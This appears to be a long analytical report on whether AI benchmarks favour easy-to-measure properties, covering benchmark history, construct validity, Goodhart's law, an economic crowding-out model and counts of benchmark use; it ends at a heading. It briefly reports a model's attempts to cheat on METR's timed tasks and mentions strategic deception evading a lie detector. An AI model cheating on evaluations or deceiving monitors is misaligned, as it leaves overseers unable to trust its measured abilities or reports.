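# Attention concentration in AI evaluation: does the field measure what matters or what is easy to measure?

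## Benchmarks, proxies and the claim that easy measures crowd out important ones

Researchers compare AI models mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand exam questions and a count of correct answers. Researchers have published hundreds of benchmarks, but a few draw much of the field's attention, meaning the research effort visible in papers, citations and the results developers report. Critics say the popular benchmarks tend to cover what is easy to measure, and that harder and more important properties get less attention as a result. This criticism is especially relevant to safety evaluation, because developers and governments rely on test results when they decide whether a powerful model is fit for release.

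Mathematics offers a current example. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, after thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists (2026) granted that language models can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics. They objected that AI companies pursue such problems "as a benchmark", when solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past a solution was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing, simplifying and putting into textbooks. OpenAI's 166-page paper contained little of the explanation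 that mathematicians normally supply, as Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* noted.

### How a dataset becomes a yardstick

In the early 1960s, Highleyman and Kamentsky of Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. According to *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024), another team had reported that its method recognised 78.4% of hand-printed characters, but Highleyman and Kamentsky got 19.6% when they tried the same method on their cards. Other laboratories wanted copies, and Highleyman mailed them with a warning that they were an "incomplete" and "temporary" standard.

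Government funding made benchmarking systematic. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had funded early AI work with few conditions. Senior language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) called this "patient money". The projects delivered far less than promised, and funding shrank in the 1970s. In 1986 the DARPA manager Charles Wayne revived it with the Common Task Framework, which required a precisely defined task, shared data, a numerical measure of success, and a neutral examiner, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. By the 2000s, one interviewee recalled, the agency's attitude was "show me the metrics". Modern benchmarks for predictive models keep this scheme. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) lists four parts: a problem to learn, a dataset with a portion held back for testing, a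 metric, and a public leaderboard.

Datasets often become standard benchmarks without a committee choosing them. A team tests its model on a convenient dataset, the model does well, and the paper gathers citations. The next team has to use the same dataset to show an improvement. After a few rounds, Orr and Kang observe, researchers treat heavy use as a form of vetting, and newer datasets that fix the old one's faults end up as supplements to it.

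ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that models sort into 1,000 classes, took this role in computer vision. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet beat its rivals on ImageNet by about 11 percentage points, a result central to the field's turn to deep learning. The best reported error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. For language models the nearest equivalent was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Moritz Hardt notes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that chief executives began reciting their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting the figure. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so models had little left to gain.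 Researchers can no longer tell the best models' scores apart, a condition they call saturation.

Attention has since moved to tests of agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. METR, a research group in Berkeley, times human programmers on a range of tasks, then estimates the task length, in human time, at which each model succeeds half the time. This measure is already hard to apply. In June 2026 METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. *The Automated Understudy*, a newsletter essay, reports that METR regarded none of the three figures as robust.

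### Constructs, proxies and two kinds of evaluation

A construct is the property a test's makers intend to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of the benchmark GSM8K, whose construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are school word problems, and a model earns a point when its answer exactly matches the stored one.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of the property they care about. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. Accurate predictions were a proxy for good recommendations. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning model, because it combined 104 algorithms and the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company had also begun streaming films, so it could see what customers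 watched, and their ratings mattered less.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures, and it depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept the same ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka infer that ImageNet is decent evidence that one model classifies images better than another. It is much weaker evidence of how often a model will misclassify images in general.

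A capability evaluation, such as METR's timed tasks, tests what a model can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter philosophical definition, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when it has a choice. One example is RealityTest, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released in June 2026 to test whether AI systems disclose their identity when users ask.

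The difference has a mathematical side. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success rises with ability θ:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply the chance rises, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. With a propensity, too much and too little can both hurt, so Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, multiply two such curves:

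P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

The limits l and u mark the acceptable range of the propensity, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the 1% chance, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. Anyone who scores a propensity this way must first decide how much of it is right, which is much harder for a trait like deference to the user than for a bet.

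### What makes a property easy to measure

A property is easy to measure when the test is cheap to run, people agree on the answers, a program can score the responses, and nobody has to observe real use. A multiple-choice question about astronomy meets all four conditions.

A slow change in users' judgement is hard to measure. Suppose that people who consult an AI model every day gradually get worse at spotting its mistakes. To detect this, a researcher would have to define good judgement, test the same people repeatedly over months or years, find comparable people who do not use the model, and rule out other causes. The developer would probably have replaced the model before the results came in. Research on search engines gives some idea of how long such evidence can take to appear. The study of Google and human memory by Betsy Sparrow and colleagues, which Hindustan Times cites, was published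 in 2011, thirteen years after Google was founded.

Most properties fall somewhere between easy and hard to measure, partly because of what measuring them costs. METR pays its programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and experienced programmers may not have weeks to spare. Lee points out that METR's tasks, like those of most benchmarks, are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify. In an ordinary workplace, goals shift during a project, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good.

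Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. For at least part of their scoring, 81.3% used exact matching and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Ease of measurement may not be the only reason. In *Benchmarking Culture*, Ben Recht attributes this pattern to a wish for fairness. In his account, evaluators make a verdict numerical so that every party will accept it and report averages so that it holds across many settings, and the work then becomes improving the average.

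Propensity tests can take the same form. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 items covering 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. A language model wrote the items, each a forced choice among three options, and a second model judged which levels of the propensity would lead to the right choice. Its judgement matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Automation made a battery of this size practical, but it does not establish whether a choice among three options predicts conduct in real work. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write that propensity tests are commonly weakly grounded in consequential situations.

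### The streetlight effect and Goodhart's law

Two old ideas recur in this debate, and people often confuse them. The streetlight effect is the tendency to study what is easy to observe. The name comes from a joke, which the philosopher Abraham Kaplan retold in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), about a drunkard who looks for his key under a street lamp, though he dropped it elsewhere, because the light is better there. Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who noted in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once authorities use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

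The streetlight effect is the tendency to look where looking is easiest. It can occur when nobody is chasing a score, and the resulting measurements may be accurate. Under Goodhart's law, a measure can become unreliable once people optimize for it, even if it tracks something very important. Funding new kinds of measurement helps against the streetlight effect. Fresh or secret test questions help against Goodhart's law, but they don't broaden what the field measures. The mathematicians' complaint is mostly of Goodhart's kind, because solving famous problems was a good sign of insight until companies made it the goal.

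How much Goodhart's law undermines a benchmark is an empirical question. Model builders competed on ImageNet for nearly a decade, yet Hardt reports that the main models of that period rank in the same order on ImageNot, a dataset designed to resemble ImageNet as little as possible. Hardt does not expect rankings on language-model benchmarks to hold up as well. Models now train on much of the internet, and one may outscore a better model because it has seen more material resembling the test.

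### Three claims and the evidence they need

The claim that attention is concentrated on a few benchmarks can be settled by counting how often papers use each one. An index of inequality such as the Gini coefficient then summarizes the counts, running from 0 when all benchmarks get equal use to 1 when a single benchmark gets all of it. A high value is not a criticism by itself, since researchers need shared benchmarks to compare results. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that the field's intense concentration on ImageNet was justified if progress on it amounts to progress on image classification.

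The ease claim is that the attention goes to what is easy to measure. Testing it requires combining the usage counts with ratings of each benchmark's ease of measurement, made by people who do not know how popular the benchmark is. The percentages from Bean and colleagues are not enough, because they count every benchmark once, however many later papers used it, and so describe what researchers build without showing what the field goes on to use.

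The crowding-out claim is that rewarding people for measuring or improving easy properties reduces effort or progress on important ones. The mathematicians warn that a flood of true-or-false results "could destroy fertile ground". Because the claim is causal, testing it requires an estimate of how much work the neglected property would have received if the benchmark had not existed or had carried no prestige. Koch and Peterson's history of the field, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) discusses, shows why this is hard to estimate. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and several other approaches faded after deep learning took off around 2014, and Koch and Peterson partly blame benchmarks that suited methods that improve with scale. They may be right, but deep learning might have displaced the other approaches anyway because it worked better, and the decline alone is not enough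 to distinguish the two explanations.

Benchmarks can also increase the total amount of research. DARPA resumed funding in the 1980s because it could now check progress, and some of the research it paid for would probably not have happened otherwise. Economic models of how people divide effort between rewarded and unrewarded tasks explain how crowding out could arise. Showing that it did arise requires an experiment, a sudden change such as the withdrawal of a popular benchmark, or testimony from people who gave up one line of work for another. Researchers also need to check effort and progress separately, since a property that nobody works on may still improve as models improve generally.

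### Naming a standard of importance

Mathematicians disagree about what is important, and the declaration brought that disagreement into the open. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agreed with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of aims. Some mathematicians solve problems to gain understanding, while others mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as the means. For this second group, a solution is more than a proxy for understanding. The declaration had over 7,000 signatures by the time Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind answered it in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argued that what counts as understanding changed with symbolic calculation and computer-assisted proof, and will change again.

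Anyone who claims that benchmarks miss what matters therefore has to name a standard. One candidate is law and official guidance, such as the EU's Code of Practice, which Romero and colleagues read as a reason to consider propensities as well as capabilities. Others are expert judgement, the economic value of a task, and records of past harm. All have gaps. Legislators act late, experts can disagree, as the mathematicians did, and wages leave out whatever nobody pays for. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues that those who build AI systems also determine how to evaluate them, and that the interests of less dominant groups are underrepresented. A panel of experts from the same circles could repeat the omission. Records of harm also favour what is easy to notice, because they contain only what somebody saw and could trace to an AI system. A gradual loss of judgement among users might never enter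 such a record, even if it worried every expert on a panel, because no single event marks it.

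## Theory: when rewarding what is measured draws effort from what is not

Around 1990, Americans were debating whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built an economic model in which the opponents can be right even if the scores are accurate and nobody cheats. The same model applies to researchers and benchmarks.

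### The multitask model

A researcher divides effort between a measured task, such as raising a benchmark score, and an unmeasured one, such as finding out why the model fails. Call the two efforts e1 and e2. Each unit of e1 brings a reward b1, and each unit of e2 brings b2. Since nobody measures the second task, b2 cannot be pay for results. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers teach some higher-order thinking without any bonus for it, and b2 stands for motives of that sort, such as curiosity or professional pride. Effort has a cost:

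C = ½(e1² + e2² + 2g·e1·e2)

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last. Work on one task also makes the other harder if g, which lies between −1 and 1, is positive, because both draw on the researcher's time and energy. It makes the other easier if g is negative.

The researcher chooses the efforts that make b1·e1 + b2·e2 − C as large as possible. At that point a little more of either effort costs exactly as much as it brings in:

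b1 = e1 + g·e2

b2 = e2 + g·e1

Putting e2 = b2 − g·e1 into the equation for b1 gives b1 − g·b2 = e1(1 − g²). Dividing by 1 − g², and repeating the steps for e2, gives:

e1 = (b1 − g·b2)/(1 − g²)

e2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²)

Suppose b2 stays at 1 while b1 rises from 1 to 1.8, perhaps because conferences begin to favour papers with record scores.

| g | b1 | e1 | e2 | e1 × e2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
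| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| −0.5 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 3.07 | 2.53 | 7.77 |

When g is 0.5, the rise in b1 reduces effort on the unmeasured task, e2, from 0.67 to 0.13, while total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.87. Whether the field is worse off depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If the value of the research is the product of the two efforts, so that each is worthless without the other, it falls from 0.44 to 0.23. If the value is their sum, it rises. When g is −0.5, the same rise in b1 increases e2 from 2.0 to 2.53. The sign of g therefore determines whether rewarding measured work reduces effort on unmeasured work (crowding out) or increases it (crowding in).

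Even when g is positive and value is the product of e1 and e2, some crowding out can be worthwhile, so a drop in effort on a neglected property does not prove harm. At b1 = 1.25, e2 has dropped to 0.5, but e1 has risen to 1 and the product has reached its maximum of 0.50. The product falls below its starting value only when b1 exceeds 1.5.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also worked out how large the reward for the measured task should be. With the cost function above, their formula becomes:

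best b1 = (B1 − g·B2)/(1 + rσ²(1 − g²))

B1 and B2 are the values of a little more effort on each task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. If B1 = B2 = 1 and the score is noiseless, the best reward when g = 0.5 is 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. When g = −0.5, it is 1.5.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest case, a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the contractor can freely shift effort between detail and punctuality, the best contract is a flat fee with no bonus for finishing on time. This result depends on their assumption that people do a certain amount of work willingly. DARPA's "patient money" of the 1960s was close to a flat fee for science.

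### What makes tasks compete in AI research

Fixed budgets raise g. An engineer who spends a week tuning a model for a leaderboard can't spend that week reading its failures, and computing time used for one experiment isn't available for another. Properties of the finished model can also compete. For example, a score that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards the model for guessing instead of admitting uncertainty.

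Shared training methods lower g. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models a benchmark designer who puts weights on test questions and a lab that responds by choosing among pretraining on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. When one of these activities improves two abilities, rewarding either ability raises both, which is the case of negative g.

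Haupt and colleagues used a family of models with 4 billion parameters to estimate the cheapest way to improve performance on each question in a common test suite. Fine-tuning was cheapest for half of the questions, reinforcement learning for a third, and pretraining for 14%. These estimates suggest that scoring labs by a plain average over all questions would encourage fine-tuning. That matters because fine-tuning on questions like those in the test may improve little besides the score, whereas broad pretraining probably improves much else. Haupt and colleagues inferred these incentives from the costs of training small models and did not observe what any lab chose to do.

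AI tools may strengthen the competition for effort between kinds of work. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models a contest in which contestants can raise their scores through creative effort, which depends on their expertise, or through mechanical effort, such as trying thousands of settings. In the model, AI makes mechanical effort easier. Past some level of AI capability, all contestants choose it, and scores no longer distinguish able contestants from the rest.

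To measure the two kinds of effort, Qiu and colleagues had a language model identify the creative and mechanical techniques in nearly 1,500 scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. Able contestants put in about 50% more creative effort than weaker ones and about the same mechanical effort, and they scored roughly 4% higher. The data fit the theoretical model's account of a world with weak AI. They don't test its prediction of crowding out, because all of the competitions took place before the surge in generative AI that followed ChatGPT.

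Qiu and colleagues recommend steeper prizes for top performers, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom often recommend weak rewards. The advice differs because creative work raises a Kaggle score, so a larger prize encourages more of it, but teaching curiosity may not raise scores on a test of basic skills. How strongly to reward a benchmark score therefore depends on how much of the valued work the score reflects, which is a question of construct validity.

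### How a popular benchmark becomes more popular

An employer can choose b1, but in research the reward for using a particular benchmark comes from many people's separate choices. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an "iron rule" in machine learning, a phrase they take from Hardt: a new method earns acceptance largely by beating the best earlier result on a relevant benchmark. Reviewers can apply this rule only where earlier results exist, so they expect the benchmarks they know. An author who uses a familiar benchmark has an easier time in review, and the resulting paper adds another score for the next author to beat. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage, because an early lead makes it easier to gain a larger one.

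Suppose two equally good benchmarks have been used 10 and 5 times. If each new paper uses one of them, with probability proportional to past use, the leader's expected share stays at two-thirds, so a lead gained by early accident persists but does not grow. If reviewers favour the leader more strongly, so that the probability is proportional to the square of past use, the leader gets 100/(100 + 25), or 80%, of the next papers, and its lead widens.

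The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics* offers another explanation for why some benchmarks are used more than others. A benchmark's success depends on the product of many factors, including its ease of use, its cost, its connection to a real problem and its resistance to gaming. A benchmark that rates 0.9 on each of six factors has an overall rating of 0.53, while one that rates 0.6 on each has 0.05. Moderate differences in quality therefore become an elevenfold difference in appeal, even if researchers don't copy each other's choices.

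If multiplication is the cause, popular benchmarks are better designed, at least by the standards of the people who use them, whereas under cumulative advantage they may only be older. Counts of how often benchmarks are used are consistent with both explanations. Cumulative advantage does not inherently favor easy measures, but researchers get the first results from cheap automatic tests sooner, and the process would then preserve those tests' lead.

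Concentration also makes results easier to compare, a benefit that critics tend to overlook. If ten teams all use one test, a reader can make 45 head-to-head comparisons. If they spread evenly over five tests, a reader can make only five. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit shared benchmarks with coordinating whole research programmes. Their best example is CASP, a contest in predicting protein structures that began in 1994. John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for models that far outperformed earlier methods on it. Protein structures are a favourable case because laboratory experiments supply the correct answers and biologists wanted those answers anyway. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* accepts that benchmarks have driven progress, but calls the scientific case for them "far less clear".

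### The streetlight dispute in alignment research

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have unusual trouble judging their own progress because the systems that worry them most do not exist yet. Some think the field has drifted toward problems where results are easy to show.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) gives a general reason to expect effort to drift toward what is easy to measure. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for helping Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote. Lowering reported crime is likewise easier to pursue than preventing crime, and Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies. He expected the pursuit of measurable goals to eventually shape society more than human intentions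 did. In the comments on the post, Carl Shulman called such intermediate scenarios unstable, since people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to reverse much of the damage. Christiano was writing about society at large. His argument extends naturally to researchers, who also work by trial and error, but the post is not evidence that they have drifted.

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, argued that researchers drift toward easy problems, mainly through selection. For example, Alice works for a few months on getting AI models to reveal what they know, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and switches topics. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge. He gets small but tangible results, so he continues and his funders keep supporting him. Invented numbers illustrate how fast this could happen. Suppose 50 newcomers start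 on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and funders renew only those with results, say 10% of the hard group and 80% of the easy group each round. After two rounds, 32 people remain on easy problems and, on average, half a person on hard ones.

Unlike in the multitask model, researchers in this account don't shift their effort in response to rewards. Paying more for work on hard problems would therefore do little if grants still ended before results could appear. Wentworth adds a psychological mechanism, in which a researcher glimpses the core of a problem, sees no way to approach it, and "flinches" back to something easier. As a remedy, Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc and letting them form a mostly separate community.

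Wentworth assumes that research drifts toward easy problems and refers readers elsewhere for the case that popular topics miss the real bottlenecks. Wentworth concedes that the selection explanation would also hold if the easy problems were the right ones to work on. A reader who later reviewed the post argued that much of the supposed streetlighting (choosing problems because they are easy) is correct prioritization by tractability.

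Haupt and colleagues' formula gives this reply some support. It sets the best weight for a single test item at v = xw/(x + rs), where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the noise in the results and r is the lab's dislike of risk. With w and rs both at 1, an item with x = 3 gets a weight of 0.75, and an item with x = 1 gets 0.5. Tractability is thus a legitimate reason for extra attention. But if w is near zero, so is the weight, however tractable the item is, and Wentworth's complaint is that w is close to zero for most of what the field does. The disagreement depends on how much today's tractable problems have to do with the dangers of later systems, and data on where researchers spend their time cannot resolve it.

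### Proxies as feedback

In the multitask model, measurement serves only to hand out rewards, and the researcher already knows what each hour of work achieves. Real researchers often don't know this, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) defends measurable proxies for that reason. The paper, by a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of AI models, recommends tying each project to a "proxy task", an objective task that would show whether the work is making progress.

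Their main example is a failure of their own. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's internal activity into components that people may be able to interpret. They tracked how accurately a limited number of components could reconstruct the original activity. This measure improved, but they could not say what that meant for the tool's usefulness. They learned more from practical tasks. For instance, they had predicted that a classifier built from these components would perform better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly did not. The tool was good at finding unexpected things inside a model, such as a hidden goal, but the team still gave it lower priority.

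This history supports part of Wentworth's complaint, since a year of skilled work went into reconstruction error, which was easy to compute but had no clear link to any goal. But the team corrected this through further measurement, without which it would have struggled to reach its conclusion. Nanda and colleagues suggest asking whether success on a proxy would really change one's mind about progress toward the goal. They also warn of Goodhart's law. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could score very well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

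Other researchers doubt that proxies should guide research from the start. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, told Nanda and colleagues that objective tasks help him as a final check but not much during the research. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the practical uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The essay *What just happened?* is more critical, arguing that pragmatic alignment research helped the three leading AI companies advance capabilities. If so, such work has a downside that its proxy tasks do not measure.

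The Center for AI Safety proposes creating metrics for neglected safety problems. It argues that anyone who wants to popularize a new subfield must first define metrics for it, because benchmarks capture researchers' attention. *Race to the Top*, a blog post written when safety benchmarks were still rare, urged the field to make creating them a high priority. A commenter added that a benchmark makes a vague quality more specific and lowers the barrier for newcomers. At the time, the Center was offering up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas.

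In the multitask model, this means adding a reward for e2. But a new benchmark usually covers only part of a property. If g is positive, an honesty test made of factual questions could draw effort away from forms of honesty that are harder to test, such as admitting a mistake halfway through a long task.

### Telling crowding out from neglect

Suppose an observer finds an effort of 1.73 on benchmark scores and 0.13 on some unmeasured property. In the multitask model, crowding out produces these figures when g = 0.5, b1 = 1.8 and b2 = 1. Neglect produces the same figures when g = 0, b1 = 1.73 and b2 = 0.13, meaning that the tasks don't affect each other and hardly anyone cares about the unmeasured one. Lowering b1 by 0.8 distinguishes the two cases, because effort on the unmeasured property (e2) rises to 0.67 under crowding out but stays at 0.13 under neglect.

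If crowding out explains the lack of work on competing properties, that work should therefore recover when companies stop reporting a prestigious score, as they did with MMLU. It should not change if the cause is neglect. Developers may move the freed effort straight to a successor benchmark, so the best test cases are those where no successor was ready. When a benchmark suddenly gains prestige, effort on related properties it doesn't measure should fall below the trend in comparable areas if there is crowding out, or rise above that trend if there is crowding in.

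If rewards are pulling people away from unmeasured topics, individual researchers should switch to measured ones. If the cause is instead the selection Wentworth describes, many of those who stay will keep their topics, and the field will change because people working on hard problems leave. Crowding out should be strongest where measured and unmeasured work share staff and a computing budget. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise employers to give measured and unmeasured tasks to different workers, so crowding out should be weaker in labs where a separate team, rewarded differently, works on hard-to-measure properties.

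A grant programme that draws researchers to a neglected property doesn't by itself show whether the tasks compete, because a higher b2 raises e2 either way. The effort on benchmark scores is more informative, since a higher b2 lowers e1 if the tasks compete and leaves it unchanged if they don't. A conference could test a change in b1 directly by telling a random half of its prospective authors, a year ahead, that reviewers would disregard benchmark records, and comparing what the two halves chose to work on.

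## Counts: how unequally benchmarks are used

The choice of index matters when researchers summarize how many papers use each benchmark, because a field that relies on a handful of benchmarks can have the same Gini coefficient as one that spreads its work across a hundred.

### Inequality and narrowness

The Gini coefficient compares every benchmark with every other. If there are n benchmarks, benchmark i has xᵢ uses, and the average is x̄, then:

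G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

If five benchmarks have 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 uses, the differences between the ten pairs add up to 250. The formula counts each pair twice, which makes 500. The average is 20 uses, so the denominator is 2 × 5² × 20 = 1,000 and the Gini is 500 / 1,000 = 0.50.

With five benchmarks, the formula gives at most 0.80 rather than 1, even if one benchmark gets all the use. Multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects for this and raises the 0.50 to 0.625.

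The top-k share is simpler: it is the fraction of all use that goes to the k most popular benchmarks. Here the top three have 90%. The effective number of benchmarks uses each benchmark's share of the total, pᵢ:

N = 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ²

The squared shares in the example add up to 0.415, so N is 2.4. The field is about as concentrated as one that splits its use equally among two or three benchmarks.

| Field | Uses | Gini | Corrected Gini | Top-three share | Effective number |
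|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 60, 20, 10, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 90% | 2.4 |
| Equal pair | 50, 50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Example with newcomers | as the example, plus five benchmarks with 1 use each | 0.69 | 0.77 | 86% | 2.7 |
| Scattered field | 25 benchmarks with 9 uses each, 75 with 1 use each | 0.50 | 0.51 | 9% | 43 |

The Gini measures inequality, not narrowness. The equal pair has a Gini of 0, even though a field with two benchmarks is very narrow. The scattered field has the same uncorrected Gini as the example but about 18 times its effective number of benchmarks.

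New benchmarks matter most for interpreting trends. Adding five that hardly anyone uses raises the Gini from 0.50 to 0.69, even though attention has spread out slightly as measured by the effective number. A rising Gini can therefore mean that researchers are concentrating more on popular benchmarks, or that they are publishing many new ones that few others adopt.

### The Papers With Code study

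*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) is the founding study in this area. It drew on Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and software linked machine-learning papers to the datasets they used. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 2,063 datasets in 133 tasks, such as face recognition and sentiment analysis.

For each task and year with at least ten papers, Koch and colleagues calculated the corrected Gini. By 2020 the median task had a Gini of 0.60. For comparison, they cite a Gini of 0.63 for incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. Using a regression that adjusted for the size and age of each task and for lasting differences between tasks, they estimated that the Gini rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020.

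Language research was a partial exception. The fitted coefficients imply that G/(1 − G) grew by about 10% a year in the reference group of tasks but by only about 1% a year in language tasks. In some versions of the model, the language trend was negative. Koch and colleagues suggest that language datasets may be easier to make because text is easy to obtain and label. If they are right, concentration grows most where new benchmarks are hardest to make.

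In more than half of the tasks, researchers had created at least 62.5% of the available datasets specifically for that task. Yet in more than half of the tasks, datasets borrowed from other tasks made up at least 57.8% of dataset use. In image generation, an extreme case, only 7.49% of papers evaluated models on datasets developed for that task.

This pattern makes the rise in the Gini harder to interpret, since adding little-used datasets is enough to raise it. Koch and colleagues found the same trend with another index, Pielou evenness. But that index also compares actual use with a perfectly equal division among all the datasets, so newcomers affect it too. In the example above, they would lower it from 0.72 to 0.60, which would look like greater concentration. The effective number would help to separate the effect of newcomers from a real rise in concentration, and anyone could calculate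 it from the data and code that Koch and colleagues released.

Koch and colleagues' results on institutions are easier to interpret. Datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of the 43,140 uses in this part of the study. With looser rules for matching papers to datasets, the number fell to nine, led by Princeton, where ImageNet originated, and Stanford. They note that some of this concentration has reasonable causes. Large datasets are expensive, and some need material that few organisations have, such as medical records or logs from self-driving cars.

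The website included 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020, but the papers it included had received 89.3% of the citations. Coverage rose from 38.9% of the 2015 papers to 68.8% of the 2020 papers. The data for later years therefore include more little-cited papers, whose authors may choose their datasets differently.

### Repeating the study after the website closed

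Meta, which had owned Papers With Code since 2019, shut it down in July 2025. According to Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), the site's address then redirected to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the leaderboards disappeared. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) describes the lost benchmark tables and links as "not fully recoverable", but Coursera's *papers with code* notes that the old data remain publicly available.

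Researchers can therefore still re-analyse the years that Koch and colleagues covered, but extending the series is harder. López-Moreno and colleagues point out that the old site accepted results from any platform, whereas Hugging Face's own benchmark pages require a public model on its site and a supported evaluation procedure. These requirements exclude many closed models and unusual tests.

A relaunched Papers with Code site opened in May 2026. It accepts papers, blog posts and code repositories, according to Hugging Face's *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*. Its developer uses AI agents to extract results and began with high-impact papers, which are a poor sample of the whole field. If researchers joined the old and new records into one series, a jump in the Gini in 2025 might reflect only the change in what the sites record. To avoid this, they would have to apply the new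 method to the old years and check that it reproduces the earlier results.

Several recent studies have language models read the papers directly instead of using such websites. The largest, *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), covers 104,482 papers from 22 conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of papers using MMLU, GSM8K and MATH (a set of mathematics problems) rose sharply from 2023. Use of ImageNet peaked in 2022, even though the conferences' total output grew from 16,951 papers that year to 25,538 in 2024.

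These counts show that the field's most-used benchmarks change, but not that language research has become more concentrated, because the number of papers on language models also grew very quickly. If the three benchmarks had ten times as many uses in a field ten times as large, their share would be the same. The supply of benchmarks grew as well. Xue and colleagues classify 10.07% of the 2022 papers as benchmark papers and 18.16% of those in their incomplete 2025 data. With so many new benchmarks, changes in the Gini and the effective number could easily seem to contradict each other.

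### Who makes the influential benchmarks

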